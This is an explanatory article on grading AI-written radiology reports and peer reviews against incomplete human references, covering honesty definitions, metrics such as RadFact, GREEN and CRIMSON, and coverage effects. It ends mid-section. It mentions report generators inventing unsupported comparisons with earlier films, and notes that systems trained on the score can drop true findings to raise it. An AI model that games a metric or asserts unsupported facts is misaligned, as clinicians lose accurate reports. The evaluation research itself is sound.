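# Grading AI honesty when the human reference is incomplete

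## Truth, honesty and the human reference

Developers often grade an AI system's text by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same task, such as a radiologist's report on the same X-ray or an editor's summary of the same article. The system earns marks for agreeing with this human reference. The method is cheap and repeatable, but it depends on the reference containing everything true and relevant and nothing false, which human texts seldom do.

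When software marks something on an X-ray that the human reading lacks, a grader who has only that reading cannot tell whether the software is wrong or the human missed something. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a study of software that marks abnormalities to aid young radiologists, describes two cases that such a grader could not tell apart. In the first, a 52-year-old woman had extensive fluid around her left lung (a pleural effusion), which everyone found. The software also marked a slight effusion on the right, which one of the younger radiologists had missed and the senior radiologist confirmed. If that younger radiologist's reading had been the reference, the software would have been penalized for a correct finding. In the second, the software marked a nodule and an area of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material)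 on a 45-year-old man's X-ray. None of the readers had detected either one, and the senior radiologist did not confirm them.

Missed effusions like the woman's are common. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 478 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, and used the more detailed CT to check the X-ray reports. CT showed a pleural effusion in 202 patients. The radiologists' X-ray reports, whose median length was five words, mentioned it for 87 of them. Reports from AIRead, a closed-source system made by Soombit.ai, which is listed among the authors' affiliations, mentioned it for 138. AIRead also reported an effusion in 22 of the 276 patients who had none, compared with 7 for the radiologists. So most of the additional effusions it reported were real, but some were false.

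That ratio does not hold everywhere. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the software's findings differed from the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. An external radiologist reviewed these differences and found 47 examinations where the report lacked a clinically relevant finding. The rest were software errors or clinically unimportant, and some arose only because the report was too terse for the software to match. Someone therefore has to check the patient's images to tell whether a statement missing from the reference is a real finding or a mistake.

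### What a reference is

People rarely write references to grade machines. A radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question, and years later a researcher takes it from the archive and scores a model against it. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method in radiology, where an automated metric compares the machine's report with one a radiologist wrote independently and produces a numerical score.

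The reason is the amount of reading radiologists would have to do. Jeong and colleagues compared nine models, and one of their four test sets holds 10,000 studies, so radiologists would have had to read up to 90,000 machine reports. Lim and colleagues did use human readers, and even their modest-sized study took 8,604 assessments, with three radiologists each assessing six reports for each of 478 patients.

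A report written for a colleague leaves things out on purpose. Jeong and colleagues note that two radiologists can reach the same view of the same film, yet one will list every normal structure while the other writes "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". Omissions also depend on the clinical question. If an intensive care doctor asks whether a tube is in the right place, the report may not mention that the heart is somewhat enlarged. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) counted such omissions by comparing reports from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with radiologists' annotations of the images. The reports did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions.

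These samples are small, and the share of findings missing from the reports depends heavily on what the reports are checked against. About 11% of effusions were missing from the CheXpert reports, compared with 57% in Lim and colleagues' emergency department. Part of this gap must come from the check itself, since an annotator looking at the same X-ray cannot see fluid that only a CT scan reveals. Reporting style probably contributes too, as Lim and colleagues note that Korean reports are typically concise. A reference's coverage is the share of true, relevant facts it contains, and measuring it requires first deciding who or what establishes those facts.

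A grader also needs a rule for findings that the reference doesn't mention. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* that, to a radiologist, "no pleural effusion" means effusion is absent, while a report that doesn't mention effusion establishes neither its presence nor its absence. Language models that check reports share no such convention. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight of them checklists with some findings left blank, followed by a sentence saying that a blank finding was absent, which agreed with the label on file. The models accepted these sentences at rates ranging from 1.0% to 97.0%.

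Designers therefore choose a rule for findings that the report does not mention, and their rules differ. *RadMatch*, a metric for radiology reports (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), treats these findings as absent, so an abnormality that only the machine reported counts as an error. Kobayashi and colleagues treat them as unlabelled. By their own counts, the first rule would usually be right. Of 195 reports that did not mention an enlarged heart, 14 belonged to patients who had one, and for effusion the figure was 16 of 81. But the rule fails when a system finds an abnormality that the patient has and the radiologist did not write down, and this is the case graders would most like to resolve.

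### Truthful, honest and faithful

Part of the trouble is that many metric designers call the reference the "ground truth". *RadReason* (2025) generated training examples using instructions that define an omission as a finding "present in the ground truth" that the machine's report lacks, where the ground truth is a radiologist's report. The term is more useful for what is actually the case, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In that sense, the fluid on the right side of the woman's chest was part of the ground truth before the senior radiologist looked.

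With that fixed, a statement is truthful if it matches the world, and a system is honest if its statements match what it itself represents as true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the difference exact. Suppose that someone asks a system for the value of some variable $Y$ and it answers $y$. The answer is truthful if and only if $Y = y$. It is honest if and only if $y$ is the most probable value by the system's own lights:

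$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ is probability according to the system's model of the world. The definition of truthfulness depends on the actual value of $Y$, but the definition of honesty does not.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI weather reporter that answers questions using a station's instruments. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the system has no sign of this, its answer "no wind" is honest, even on a windy day when it is false. But if the system has learned about the jam and infers from the other instruments that a wind is probably blowing, repeating the gauge's reading is dishonest, even if the air happens to be still.

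Friedl and colleagues prove that when a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. A single chest X-ray rarely supplies that much information. In Lim and colleagues' study, CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients, but neither the radiologists' X-ray reports nor AIRead's ever mentioned it, an omission nobody would call dishonest.

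A grader who checks statements therefore measures truthfulness at best. Honesty depends on what the system holds internally, and getting the system to report that is a separate problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

A third property is faithfulness, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines as staying consistent with the source the system received. The survey keeps "factuality" for agreement with the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives an example in which the two conflict. If the source passage contains the claim that water has a smell, a summary with the words "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful.

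People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which is a good reason to use it sparingly. Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into those that contradict the source and those that the source can neither support nor refute, and they point out that the second kind may be correct. In Lim and colleagues' study, a hallucination was any information that a reader could not derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier film. Such a statement might well be true of the patient, but the system had no grounds for it.

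References can fail the same test. A radiologist who can see last month's film can properly write that nothing has changed, but a model that receives only today's film has no basis for that sentence. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch source-reference divergence and identify it as the main way data cause hallucination, because a model trained on such pairs learns to produce text that its input doesn't support. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) reports the typical result that both report-writing systems it examined had a strong tendency to refer to earlier studies that did not exist.

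The two basic kinds of error in an output are omissions, which are true, relevant facts it leaves out, and false findings, which are statements the evidence does not support. Both definitions refer to the patient and the evidence, not to a reference. Many published error counts use the same words for differences between two texts, so it is worth checking which sense an author means.

### Precision, recall and F1

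Most scores that compare two lists of statements build on precision and recall. Suppose that the output contains $s$ statements, the reference contains $r$, and $m$ of them match one to one. Precision is the share of the output's statements that match something in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that the output contains. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{s} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{r} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{s + r}$$

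If an output has eight statements, the reference has five, and four match, then precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/5 = 0.80 and F1 is 8/13, or about 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If an output has one statement, and it matches one of ten in the reference, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is about 0.18.

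Deciding what matches takes judgement. In RadMatch, "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" can match two separate statements about the left and right sides. If one report has "moderate pulmonary edema" and the other "no pulmonary edema", Corbière and colleagues pair the two and count one error, where a cruder method would count an omission and a false finding. Their precision score also ignores normal statements that the reference lacks, so a system does not lose precision for adding that it found no pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), as it would under a plain count. The grade also depends on the software that turns free text into findings. Kozłowski (2026) observes in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* that a cell marked "correct" in such a benchmark can hide disagreement in the clinical report, in the machine's report, or in the program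 that extracts labels from them.

The formulas don't specify which list supplies $r$. Recall measures agreement with one person's text if the list comes from the reference, but it measures how much of the truth the output contains if the list includes all the true, relevant facts. These two measures can differ a great deal.

### Three ways to grade

Reference-based grading scores an output by its agreement with a reference, as RadMatch does. World-grounded grading scores each statement against the image, document, record or outcome it is about. For example, *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) has one model estimate the probability of each finding in a set from the X-ray, then scores the report's claims against those estimates without any reference. Expert adjudication has specialists judge the outputs directly, ideally without knowing who wrote them, as Lim and colleagues' three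 radiologists did.

Under reference-based grading, the human report gets full marks by construction, so a machine report can never score higher. But human reports also contain errors. When radiologists checked both kinds of report for *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), they found that 97.7% of sentences in the human reports and 97.4% in the machine reports were free of error. Unlike a score for agreement with the original, the scale that radiologists used for the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) can rank a machine report above the original. Its top grade is for a machine report that contains key findings missing from the original and would lead to correct treatment where the original would not.

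### A running example

In an invented example, a chest X-ray has ten true, reportable facts. The radiologist's reference contains six of them, so its coverage is 60%. The reference also contains the stock phrase "unchanged from prior". The systems under test receive only this X-ray, so nothing in their input supports the phrase.

System A writes the same six facts and the stock phrase. System B writes all ten facts and no stock phrase.

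Each statement in an output is either true or false, and either in the reference or not, which gives four combinations. "False" here includes statements the evidence doesn't support, because a system that writes "unchanged" with nothing to compare against is guessing, even when it is right.

| | In the reference | Not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The six facts that A and B both wrote | The four further facts that only B wrote |
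| **False or unsupported** | "Unchanged from prior", which only A wrote | Empty in this example; an imaginary nodule would go here |

The woman's slight right effusion belongs in the top right cell, if the reference is the reading that lacked it. The man's unconfirmed nodule belongs in the bottom right. The bottom left cell holds stock phrases and the reference writer's mistakes, such as the seven effusions in Lim and colleagues' study that radiologists reported but CT did not show. A grader can find a statement's column by comparing it with the reference, but needs evidence from outside the two texts to find its row, which depends on whether the statement is true.

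The table covers only what a system wrote. System A also left out four facts, the same four that the radiologist left out. Schwartz and colleagues call this a blind spot of reference-based comparison, because when both texts omit a finding, neither contains evidence of the omission.

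## How comparison with a reference misjudges true statements

When a system reports something true that the radiologist did not write, most reference-based metrics count it as an error. The size of the penalty depends on how the metric compares the two texts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose software package *RadEval* collects these metrics, describe how radiology researchers first counted shared words, then compared extracted findings, and now often ask a language model to compare the reports.

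### Shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, the oldest metrics still in common use, come from machine translation and summarization. BLEU measures what share of the one- to four-word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and compares its length with the length of each text.

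Neither calculation involves the meaning of the words. If the reference is "no pleural effusion", the false output "small pleural effusion" shares two of its three words with the reference, while the true output "the pleural spaces are clear" shares only one of five, so the false output scores higher. A true finding missing from the reference adds words that match nothing, so it lowers BLEU about as much as an invented finding of the same length.

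### Labels and graphs

CheXbert is a program that labels the findings in a report. According to *CheXbert* (2020), it marks each of 13 findings, such as edema or consolidation, as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. A fourteenth entry, "No Finding", is either positive or blank. To grade a machine's report, a researcher runs the program on that report and the human reference, then computes F1 from the two sets of labels.

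Blank and negative are still different labels at this stage, but F1 requires a yes or no for each finding. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026) converts present findings to 1 and absent, uncertain or unmentioned findings to 0. The scoring code leaves out findings marked uncertain in the reference, but counts those missing from the reference as negative. So if a radiologist doesn't mention an enlarged heart and the system does, the system gets a false positive. A true finding that isn't on the form, such as a cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck), doesn't affect the score.

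Entity graphs do not use a fixed form. *RadGraph* (2021) introduced 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, along with a model that marks up new reports the same way. *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022) explains the scheme and builds a metric on the model. An entity is a word or phrase that names a body part or an observation, and an observation can be definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation joins two entities, for example by placing an observation at a body part. The metric, RadGraph F1, measures how much the graphs of the two reports overlap.

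The comparison breaks "small left pleural effusion" into several entities and the links between them. If the reference does not mention the effusion, none of these has a match. A system therefore loses more points for describing an unrecorded finding in detail than for naming it in one word.

### Language models as graders

*MAIRA-2* (2024), which presents a report-writing system of the same name, introduced a metric called RadFact. A language model judges whether the reference entails each sentence of the machine's report, meaning that the sentence must be true if the reference is. RadFact's logical precision is the share of sentences that pass this test. Its logical recall is the share of reference sentences that pass when the model checks them against the machine's report.

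Checking for entailment handles paraphrase, since "the pleural spaces are clear" follows from "no pleural effusion". It doesn't help when the reference leaves something out. A report that doesn't mention the right lung doesn't entail a right-sided effusion, so a sentence reporting one fails just as it would if the report had ruled the effusion out.

*MAIRA-2* describes logical precision, the share of the system's sentences that the reference supports, as a measure of how truthful the output is. The system scored 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, and the paper takes this as a sign that models still make errors. Some of the other 47.1% of sentences were surely errors, but the score doesn't show how many.

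On another test set in the same paper, GR-Bench, RadFact's logical scores were a little above 70%. A thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 randomly chosen reports from that set and accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes. This check is too small to be conclusive, with only 20 reports and one reader, and RadFact also fails sentences that are only partly right, such as one that reports a pneumothorax correctly but not that it has improved. Still, most of the sentences that failed RadFact's test seem to have been acceptable to a radiologist.

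GREEN counts errors instead of sentences. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 list the differences between 100,000 pairs of reports, then trained a smaller model to do the same. The model counts the findings that match and sorts the differences into six types of error, each either clinically significant or not. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

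One of the six error types is a false report of a finding, which the grading model can identify only by checking the reference. Another is a comparison with an earlier film when the reference contains no such comparison. An unfounded "unchanged from prior" therefore counts as an error only if the radiologist didn't also write it.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, make the rule explicit. They define a false finding as an abnormal finding that is in the machine's report and absent from the reference, and they call it a hallucination. Their metric ignores normal findings and weights abnormal ones by importance. An urgent finding counts 1, a finding that would change treatment but isn't urgent counts 0.5, one that needs no action counts 0.25, and an expected or benign one counts 0. Let $W$ be the total weight of the findings in the reference, $C$ the weight of those that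 the machine's report matches (less deductions for wrong details), and $E$ the weight of its false findings. Then

$$S = \frac{C - E}{W}$$

If nothing in the reference has any weight, $S$ is 1 when $E = 0$ and $-E$ otherwise. When $S$ is negative, the final score is $-(E - C)/(1 + E - C)$, which keeps it above −1.

Weighting errors by urgency is sensible if the reference is complete, but with an incomplete reference it penalizes the most valuable discoveries most heavily. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening build-up of air around a lung, and reports the film as normal. A system that also calls the film normal scores 1, while a system that reports the pneumothorax has $E = 1$ and scores −0.5, the same score it would get for making the finding up.

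### Scoring the running example

The invented reference has seven statements, counting the stock phrase. System A wrote the same seven, so its F1 is 14/14, or 1.00. Six of System B's ten statements match, which gives it an F1 of 12/17, or 0.71.

If the reference instead lists the ten true facts, six of A's seven statements match it. A then scores 12/17 and B scores 20/20, the reverse of their scores against the original reference.

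A also ranks first on the language-model metrics. The figures below assume that each fact is a non-urgent abnormal finding that would change treatment, that each takes one sentence, and that the stock phrase counts as unimportant under GREEN and CRIMSON.

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the reference | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| RadFact logical precision | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| RadFact logical recall | 1.00 | 0.86 |
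| GREEN | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| CRIMSON | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| F1 against the ten true facts | 0.71 | 1.00 |

B's recall is below 1 only because it left out the stock phrase. Its CRIMSON score depends on what the four further facts are. If they are benign, B scores 1.00, the same as A. If they are urgent, B scores −0.50, below the 0 that a normal report would score.

### Agreement with radiologists

Designers often test these metrics on ReXVal, a set of 50 X-ray studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in each candidate report. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of candidate reports on the same X-ray and calculated how often each metric gave the higher score to the report with fewer errors. Guessing would be right half the time. The rates were 45.1% for BLEU, 50.2% for ROUGE-L, 59.3% for CheXbert F1, 65.3% for RadGraph F1, 72.6% for RadFact, 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9%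 for CRIMSON.

The newer metrics are clearly better, but perhaps only at comparing two texts the way a radiologist would. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ReEvalMed* that the ReXVal radiologists were given the original report and a candidate, and counted the errors in the candidate. The radiologists therefore worked from the same incomplete reference as the metrics. The candidates were also reports on other patients, chosen because some metric rated them similar to the original. Such a report could only by coincidence contain a finding that is true of the original patient but missing from the original report, so ReXVal hardly tests that case.

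Schwartz and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which two radiologists marked errors in 100 machine-written reports and in the original reports on the same X-rays, so the originals no longer served as the answer key. When ranking the machine reports by their false findings, RadFact and GREEN agreed with the radiologists between 52% and 59% of the time, compared with 77% and 71% on ReXVal. CRIMSON still agreed 76% of the time.

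Incomplete references can't account for all of that drop. These comparisons were harder because they were between different patients, and the two readers' rankings agreed only 58% to 71% of the time. CRIMSON may have done well partly because it gives no weight to benign findings. Baharoon and colleagues observe that radiologists vary a great deal in reporting them.

### How coverage changes the scores

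The running example follows from a general rule. Let $p$ be the share of an output's statements that are true. Let $c$ be the chance that one of its true statements also appears in the reference, and $e$ the chance that one of its false statements does. Then

$$\text{measured precision} = pc + (1 - p)e \approx pc$$

The approximation holds when the output and the reference rarely share a false statement. System B has $p = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, so its measured precision is 0.6. The approximation fails for System A because its one unsupported statement is a stock phrase that the radiologist also used, so $e = 1$. Its true statements are the ones the radiologist chose, so $c = 1$. A's measured precision is therefore 1, although its true precision is 6/7.

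The value of $c$ therefore depends on both texts. If the system chooses facts independently of the radiologist, $c$ equals the coverage of the reference. It is higher if the system tends to write what radiologists write. The *MAIRA-2* figures for GR-Bench, 70% by RadFact and 91% by the radiologist, would fit a $c$ of roughly 0.77. The same system's logical precision was 56% on PadChest-GR, a test set with shorter reports, and the paper suggests the short reports as one reason.

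A perfectly truthful system can get a measured precision above $c$ only by leaving out true statements that the radiologist would not have written. This matters a good deal if developers also train on the score.

Researchers often accept these errors because they only want to know which system is better. This works if $c$ is the same for both systems. Suppose two systems have true precisions of 0.90 and 0.80, and $c$ is 0.6 for each. Their measured precisions are 0.54 and 0.48, so the order is right, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to six. Because the gap is smaller and the scores are now near 0.5, where chance variation is greatest, detecting the difference with the same confidence takes about five and a half times as many statements, if the statements are independent.

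The order reverses when the less truthful system has a large enough advantage in $c$. For example, a system with a true precision of 0.95 that often reports things radiologists leave out might have a $c$ of 0.60, which gives it a measured precision of 0.57. A system with a true precision of 0.80 that has learned the local radiologists' habits might have a $c$ of 0.75, which gives it a measured precision of 0.60. Ignoring shared false statements, the ranking reverses when the ratio of the two values of $c$ (1.25 here) exceeds the ratio of the two true precisions (about 1.19). As systems become more accurate, their true precisions get closer together, so smaller differences in habit are enough to reverse the order.

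Recall is less predictable. If a system finds 70% of the true facts, and its misses are unrelated to the radiologist's, it also finds about 70% of the facts in the reference. Measured recall is then about right, however short the reference is. But radiologists and software tend to miss the same things, because a faint shadow is hard for both to see. This makes measured recall too high, since a fact missing from both texts never counts as an omission. In Lim and colleagues' study, for example, AIRead has no omissions of fluid around the heart when graded against the radiologists' X-ray reports, but 59 when graded against CT.

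### Earlier versions of the problem

People who evaluate search engines have dealt with incomplete references for decades, because nobody can read millions of documents for every query. At the Text Retrieval Conference, an evaluation campaign that began in 1992, assessors judge only a pool of documents drawn from the top results of the participating systems. The usual measures count every unjudged document as irrelevant. This works acceptably for systems that contributed to the pool, but a later system that finds different relevant documents is penalized for them. A measure called bpref avoids this penalty by using only judged documents.

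Machine learning has a theory for this kind of problem, called learning from positive and unlabelled examples, which Kobayashi and colleagues apply to X-ray reports. Some examples are confirmed positives, and the rest could be positive or negative. A model that learns to predict which examples are labelled will underestimate the chance that an example is positive by a factor of $c$, here the share of positives that are labelled. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, $c$ is the same for every example, so the model still ranks the examples correctly, and dividing its predictions by $c$ corrects the probabilities.

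Ranking systems fairly requires the same condition, and human writers rarely meet it. A radiologist, for example, is more likely to mention a large effusion than a slight one. Peer reviewers are also selective, and a recent benchmark measures how selective they are.

### Peer review

For *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) collected 3,900 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They used language models to split the papers' reviews into comments and sort these into 23 subcategories, such as experimental design, notation and ethics. When PhD students checked a sample of 50 papers, the categories were entirely correct for about 85% of the reviews, weighted by length.

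A single reviewer covered 5.10 of the 23 subcategories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.23, or 40%. Some gaps are expected, since few papers give any reason to discuss plagiarism. But for about 17% of the papers, no reviewer discussed the significance of the work, which is one of the main criteria for accepting a paper.

To test whether these gaps bias grading, Deng and colleagues took reviews by four AI models and split each into comments in subcategories that the human reviewers had covered and comments in other subcategories. A language model scored both parts against the same human reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only papers for which neither part was more than twice as long as the other. Comments in uncovered subcategories scored 0.23 points lower on average, and they scored lower for all four models.

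That average probably overstates the bias. The gap was 0.27 for correctness, which the judge assesses by agreement with the human reviews. But it was also 0.15 for clarity, which shouldn't depend on what the human reviewers discussed. Perhaps the comments in uncovered subcategories really were somewhat worse, or perhaps giving low marks for correctness led the judge to give lower marks on the other scales. Either way, the effect of the missing references on correctness may be nearer 0.1 than 0.3. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the uncovered comments were valid.

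Measuring word overlap produced a larger distortion. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.2 had the lowest BLEU score but the highest average on the benchmark's own scales. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, beat it on BLEU but scored below the human reviewers on those scales. Deng and colleagues add that several of the systems with the best overlap scores had been trained on human reviews, which is consistent with such training raising $c$. The benchmark's own ranking is open to question because GPT-5-Mini was the judge and may score related models such as GPT-5.2 too highly.

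The benchmark scores an AI comment only if a human reviewer also commented on that paper in the same subcategory, and it separately reports how many subcategories the AI review covers. An AI reviewer therefore no longer loses marks for raising a topic the human reviewers missed. But nobody checks the skipped comments, so a sound criticism and an invented one add equally to the coverage score. The original problem also remains within each subcategory. Suppose the human reviewers criticized a paper's baselines and the AI found a real flaw in its test data. Both comments concern experimental design, so the judge grades the AI's comment by how well it agrees with the human reviewers' comment.

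Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, handle silence differently. They test question answering on the emails of fictional companies, and their judge labels each claim in an answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Only incorrect claims count against the answer:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{incorrect claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Systems A and B would both score 1.00 under this rule, because B's four further facts would count as unverifiable. That is fairer to B, but the formula also rewards padding. An answer with one incorrect claim out of five scores 0.80, and adding five unverifiable claims raises its score to 0.90. A separate score for whether the retrieved emails support each claim discourages such padding, but computing it requires evidence from outside the reference.

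### Whether extra detail is noise

Reference-based grading can reasonably be defended because radiologists and reviewers choose what to write, and a report that lists every trivial abnormality makes the important one harder to find. On this view, the reference records what matters, and system B deserves its lower score because its additional facts are clutter.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the double-reading study, the software disagreed with the radiologist's report on 5,289 X-rays, and the report had missed a clinically relevant finding on only 47 of them. A reviewer's silence can also be informative in peer review. Deng and colleagues found that reviewers who mention plagiarism give overall scores about 1.5 points lower than those who don't, which suggests that reviewers raise the subject mainly when they see a problem.

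But the defence would only justify giving B no credit for its further facts, whereas the metrics count them as false. Li and colleagues consulted clinicians and report that clinicians generally tolerate benign incidental findings in a report as long as these don't interfere with diagnosis or treatment. CRIMSON gives such findings zero weight, which fits that attitude. But the defence conflicts with the metric's own guideline for all findings weighted above zero. A finding that the guideline classes as urgent can't be clutter, yet it carries the largest penalty when the reference lacks it.

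The defence also assumes that the writer saw the finding and chose not to mention it. In Lim and colleagues' study, the X-ray reports did not mention more than half of the effusions seen on CT. Some were probably invisible on the X-ray. The radiologist may have overlooked others, and may have considered some too small to mention. The defence applies only to this last group, and we can't tell from the reports which effusions belong to it.

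If brevity matters, a grader can score it directly. Sutradhar and colleagues have their judge mark each statement as relevant or superfluous, separately from whether it is correct, so a true but unnecessary remark lowers the relevance score without affecting soundness. On short questions, two systems had almost identical final scores (0.765 and 0.766), although one covered more of the reference answer (0.67 against 0.60 for completeness) and was less relevant to the question (0.57 against 0.68).

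## Stock phrases and missing context in references

A radiologist reporting an X-ray usually also has the referring doctor's reason for the scan, the patient's medical history and sometimes earlier films. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts the contents of chest X-ray reports by the information each part requires. The image supplies the abnormal findings, but comparisons require earlier films, and a note that the radiologist phoned the results through at 4 p.m. requires knowledge of the call. A system that receives only the image has neither the earlier films nor any knowledge of the call.

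*Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* notes some less obvious gaps. Some findings in the references came from a particular view of the chest, but the systems trained on only one view per report, which may have been a different one. The generated reports also often gave distances in centimetres, such as the height of a breathing tube above the point where the windpipe divides, although the systems had no exact scale. Some of these distances were correct, but they were guesses based on numbers in the training reports.

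### Comparisons with earlier films

Comparisons with earlier studies are the most common kind of text that a single image cannot support. Nguyen and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR training reports for keywords and found that 52.6% mentioned an earlier study. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that put the figure above 76%. The two counts probably used different definitions, since words like "stable" imply an earlier film without mentioning one.

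What a model saw in training partly determines how often it writes such phrases when it has no earlier study to compare. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee et al., 2025) trained two copies of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that reads images, on different versions of the same data. One copy saw a single X-ray for each report. The other also saw further views, the reason for the scan, technical details and up to two earlier studies, where these existed. Kang and colleagues then gave both models new X-rays without this context and counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged", "new" and "worsening".

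The model trained on single images used one of these words in 22.9% of its findings sections, which describe the image, and in 43.8% of its impressions, which summarize the conclusions. The rates for the model trained with context were 10.7% and 25.8%. Presumably that model had learned to compare mainly when it had something to compare with. The rates are approximate because the list includes "increased", which can describe a single film, and lacks "again", which usually implies an earlier one.

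The score for clinical accuracy hardly registered this improvement. On the main test set, where neither model received context, the results were as follows.

| Section and training data | Reports with comparison words | F1 for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, single image | 28.5% | 40.2 |
| Findings, with context | 13.3% | 40.6 |
| Impression, single image | 45.6% | 52.7 |
| Impression, with context | 27.0% | 51.6 |

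Unsupported comparisons fell by about half in one section and two fifths in the other. F1 changed by about a point or less, rising in one section and falling in the other, so a developer who looked only at F1 would not have noticed the drop in unsupported comparisons.

Recent systems still have this problem. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), two physicians assessed 22 pairs of reports, each with one report from a new system and one from the model it was meant to improve. The new system made fewer unsupported comparisons, but still made them in 9 of its 22 reports.

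### Routine negatives and the meaning of silence

A radiologist reading a normal chest X-ray could write "No acute cardiopulmonary process" or "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia". Nguyen and colleagues point out that nothing in the image favors one over the other. The choice depends largely on what the referring doctor asked.

They tested this on the MIMIC-CXR training reports. For each condition, they excluded the reports that found or suspected it, then calculated how often the remaining reports explicitly ruled it out. When the referring doctor's note mentioned pneumothorax, 42.7% of the remaining reports ruled it out, compared with 9.1% when the note did not mention it. The figures were 25.0% and 8.9% for pneumonia, and 14.0% and 0.3% for fractures. Of the 13 conditions, only an enlarged heart showed no significant difference (6.2% and 5.8%).

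So even when a doctor asks about pneumothorax and the radiologist doesn't report one, the report usually doesn't rule it out by name. A broader phrase such as "no acute process" may cover it. This supports the common rule that an unmentioned condition is absent, but how safe the rule is depends on the question. Let $q$ be the share of patients who have the condition, $a$ the chance that the radiologist mentions it when it is present, and $n$ the chance that the radiologist rules it out by name when it is absent. If the radiologist never states the opposite of the truth, then

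$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + (1-q)(1-n)}$$

Suppose $q$ = 10% and $a$ = 90% (both invented). With the 9.1% above as $n$, a patient whose report does not mention pneumothorax has a 1.2% chance of having one. With 42.7%, the chance rises to 1.9%, because more of the patients without one have reports that rule it out. But a radiologist who has been asked about pneumothorax will also look harder for it. If that raises $a$ to 98%, the chance falls to 0.4%. So a report that doesn't mention pneumothorax can be stronger or weaker evidence that the patient doesn't have one, and a grader who has only the report's findings doesn't know which case applies.

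Reporting habits also differ between sets of reports. The MIMIC-CXR training reports contain an average of 0.485 explicit negatives each, and the test reports only 0.255, so a system that has learned the training set's habit will write more negatives than the test references contain. Nguyen and colleagues saw this affect the ranking of two systems they built, one that retrieves sentences from old reports and one that writes new ones. On the full test set, the retrieval system was 2.9 points better at matching the references' negatives. On reports where the doctor had asked about pneumothorax, for which the training and test sets are most alike, the writing system was 7.7 points better.

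Much of the text in normal reports is standard wording, so a routine negative does not show that the radiologist checked for the condition on this film, and a system can match it without using the image. Corbière and colleagues found that 955 of the 2,198 normal training reports in CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, used the same or similar wording. Chest X-ray reports varied more, but 1,136 of the 62,101 normal training reports in MIMIC-CXR shared the same findings section word for word.

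### House style

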